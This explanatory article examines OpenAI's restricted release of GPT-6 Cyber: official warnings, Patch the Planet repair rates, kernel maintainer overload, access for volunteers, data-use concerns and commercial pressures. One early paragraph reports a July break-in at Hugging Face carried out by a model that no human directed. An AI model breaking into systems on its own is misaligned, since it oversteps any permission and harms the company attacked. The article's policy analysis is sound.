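The title of Shao's article refers to growing alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks, but the article describes no particular attack. Much of the alarm came from official warnings and incidents before the autumn.

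In May, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that people with little technical skill could use public AI models for malicious purposes. It advised organizations to assume that AI-driven exploitation might get past preventive controls and outpace vendors' fixes, The Hacker News reported. By late June, intelligence agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US had also warned about frontier models, writing that "the timeline is not years, it is months". These forecasts and planning advice support preparing early, but they aren't evidence that criminals had used AI in a particular attack.

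AI's role is much clearer in the July break-in at Hugging Face, which no human attacker directed. The incident shows that models can break into a real company without being told to. It is weaker evidence of what criminals could do with AI, because they would need a comparable model and a way around its safeguards.

Government agencies had published little about GPT-6 Cyber itself by early December. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said in June that it had worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before release, but no comparable government findings on GPT-6 Cyber appear to be public. Maintainers and independent researchers had also said little about the model, and most of their comments on AI-found flaws predate its release.

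### Whether faster discovery helps while repair lags

OpenAI launched Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits on June 22 to address the shortage of repairs. HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws, and the security firm Calif also take part. More than 30 open-source projects had committed to participate by the launch, including Python, the Go programming language and the download tool cURL.

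Maintainers first explain their priorities and how they want to receive reports. Security researchers paid by OpenAI then use its models to examine the code. They confirm the findings and help develop and test patches before asking the maintainers to review anything. Projects also receive ChatGPT Pro subscriptions, credits for OpenAI's API and, under some conditions, its Codex Security tool. OpenAI is therefore arguing that finding flaws faster helps if there are also people to fix them.

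The security writer Chris Hughes replied that the program's dashboard showed fewer than a quarter of the flaws fixed. OpenAI's August totals also suggest that many flaws remained unfixed, but the share fixed varies widely depending on what one counts.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted patches per issue found | 143 ÷ 858 | 17% |
| Patches written per issue found | 263 ÷ 858 | 31% |
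| Patches accepted out of those written | 143 ÷ 263 | 54% |

The 17 percent figure is closest to Hughes's measure. If half of the 858 issues were duplicates or false alarms, the rate for real flaws would be 33 percent.

A low repair rate early in a program doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers are falling behind. Suppose a program finds 100 flaws a month and maintainers fix every one exactly four months later. After five months, the program has found 500 flaws and maintainers have fixed 100, or 20 percent. After a year at the same pace, they have fixed 800 of 1,200, or 67 percent. The number of confirmed flaws still open after, say, 90 days would be a better measure.

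OpenAI's largest repair figures come from Codex Security. By June, the tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and an automated process had classified another 500,000 the same way. OpenAI didn't give the total number of findings alongside these figures, so readers can't calculate a fix rate from them. The automated count may include findings that disappeared because developers rewrote or deleted the code for other reasons.

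Kernel maintainers have good reason to worry about the volume of exploits to review. By late June, OpenAI's Daybreak work had produced 24 exploits for local privilege escalation in Linux, according to The Hacker News. The July study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166, and the November run produced 948. These efforts differed in size and method, so the counts don't measure how much the models improved, but each batch added to the review work. Before GPT-6 Cyber came out, Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quoted maintainers who described themselves as "completely overwhelmed".

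Better reports have made part of the problem worse, because a maintainer can close a false report but has to act on a true one. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman had found earlier AI-written reports more funny than worrying. In an interview that Willison (2026) quoted in April, he said this had changed about a month before, and that open-source projects were now getting AI-made reports that were "good" and "real".

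The custom of answering vulnerability reports promptly adds to the pressure on maintainers. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go project's security team, writes that maintainers are free to ignore ordinary bug reports and suggested changes. For years, he taught new team members that vulnerability reports were an exception, because researchers who report a flaw privately are doing the project a favor and maintainers owe them a prompt reply, updates and eventually credit. This was reasonable when each report took a person days or weeks of work, but a small team can't keep it up if an automated system sends hundreds at once.

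Even so, a low fix rate doesn't show that finding flaws does harm. Suppose attackers will find 100 flaws in a program next year. If defenders find the same 100 first and fix a quarter of them in time, attackers can use 75 instead of all 100. Daybreak found a 23-year-old memory flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that an attacker could have discovered at any time since it was introduced.

Finding more flaws can do harm if it delays more urgent repairs. Suppose a maintainer can fix ten flaws a month and used to receive reports of ten, all serious. If 100 now arrive, and only ten are serious, a maintainer who picks at random will fix one serious flaw a month on average. Sorting the reports would then protect users more than finding another 100 flaws. GPT-6 Cyber can help with this, because a working exploit is good evidence that a flaw deserves attention, and Patch the Planet's researchers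 can do some of the sorting. Hughes's figure is a strong reason to spend more on repair, though it gives only weak support for ending the search for flaws.

### Large firms and volunteer maintainers

O'Shei accepts the basic reason for restricting GPT-6 Cyber, that open access would invite misuse faster than maintainers could review code. But he objects that vetting favors companies that can afford "high-tier compliance contracts". The open-source projects those companies depend on don't have the budget for such contracts, and their maintainers have to deal with what other people's tools find.

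OpenAI agrees in principle that a few organizations shouldn't monopolize defensive AI. But the program it started in June for security partners listed 28 companies, including Accenture, Cisco and IBM, which could build GPT-5.5 into their own products and services. Those companies' customers get some of the benefit without using the model directly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, it also gave more organizations and individual security researchers early access to Astra for defensive work, Riley reported.

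When a large firm has access to GPT-6 Cyber, how much volunteers gain depends on what the firm does with the flaws it finds. Suppose the company behind Larkspur, the invented hospital program, finds a flaw in a small library that Larkspur uses to read scanned images and that one volunteer maintains. The company can repair its own copy the same afternoon, but everyone else who uses the library remains vulnerable until the volunteer fixes it. If the company sends the volunteer a tested patch, its access helps the public. If it sends only a report, the volunteer has to write the fix urgently, and if it keeps the flaw to itself, nobody else benefits.

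Giving the volunteer GPT-6 Cyber would be of limited help, because the volunteer would have more findings but no more time to deal with them. It would be more useful to require approved companies that find a flaw in someone else's open-source code to send a tested patch with their report. Big security teams could do this easily. The requirement would address much of O'Shei's objection without giving the model to people OpenAI can't vet, though volunteers would still depend on outsiders to examine their code.

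Independent researchers had a separate complaint about Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier open to individuals. In late October, OpenAI began telling members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, including their safeguards against misuse. According to Johnson, this applied even to people who had chosen not to share their data. Some researchers feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them.

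Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that the company had since clarified the policy. He said users could still opt out of having their Daybreak work used for training, and that OpenAI wanted the data to prevent abuse of its models. This addresses the most serious fear if OpenAI keeps to the policy. The users' first reading was still reasonable, because a notice about improving models sounds like one about training. Researchers whose sessions contain unpublished vulnerabilities also have to trust OpenAI with them, whatever it uses the data for.

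### How far sales shaped the release

Gartner forecasts $51.3 billion in AI cybersecurity spending for 2026, which helps explain why OpenAI wants security customers. But most of that money will go to other companies, so the forecast is a poor guide to what GPT-6 Cyber is worth to OpenAI.

In August, OpenAI argued that trusted defenders should get advanced models first because attackers would increasingly use AI and defenders had a narrowing window to prepare. This argument also helps sell those models, which is a reason to check it against other sources. The Canadian and joint intelligence warnings, from agencies with no cyber model to sell, point in the same direction.

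OpenAI could have sold GPT-6 Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer on the first day but started with a small group, so it doesn't seem to have been trying to earn as much as possible right away. It may still have expected to profit later. A restricted model can attract large companies to OpenAI's other security products, and the product Forlini described was meant to be sold alongside it. Patch the Planet's free subscriptions and credits help maintainers and also get influential programmers used to OpenAI's tools.

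Commercial motives are easier to see in the publicity. OpenAI centered its announcements on exact counts of flaws and exploits, but said only that the Linux repairs were moving quickly. Exploit totals make better headlines, and $1.2 million is a modest price for a demonstration that news outlets around the world reported. The totals are still worth publishing because defenders need to know what models can do, but a regular count of the fixes that maintainers had accepted and distributions had shipped would be more useful to the public.

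Competition also made it harder for OpenAI to wait. In late September, Google began offering vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, and Anthropic reorganized its program for defenders a week later. If one company rejects a security team, or its model keeps refusing the team's requests, the team can apply to another. This competition gives defenders better tools sooner, but also pressures all three companies to approve customers faster and refuse fewer requests.
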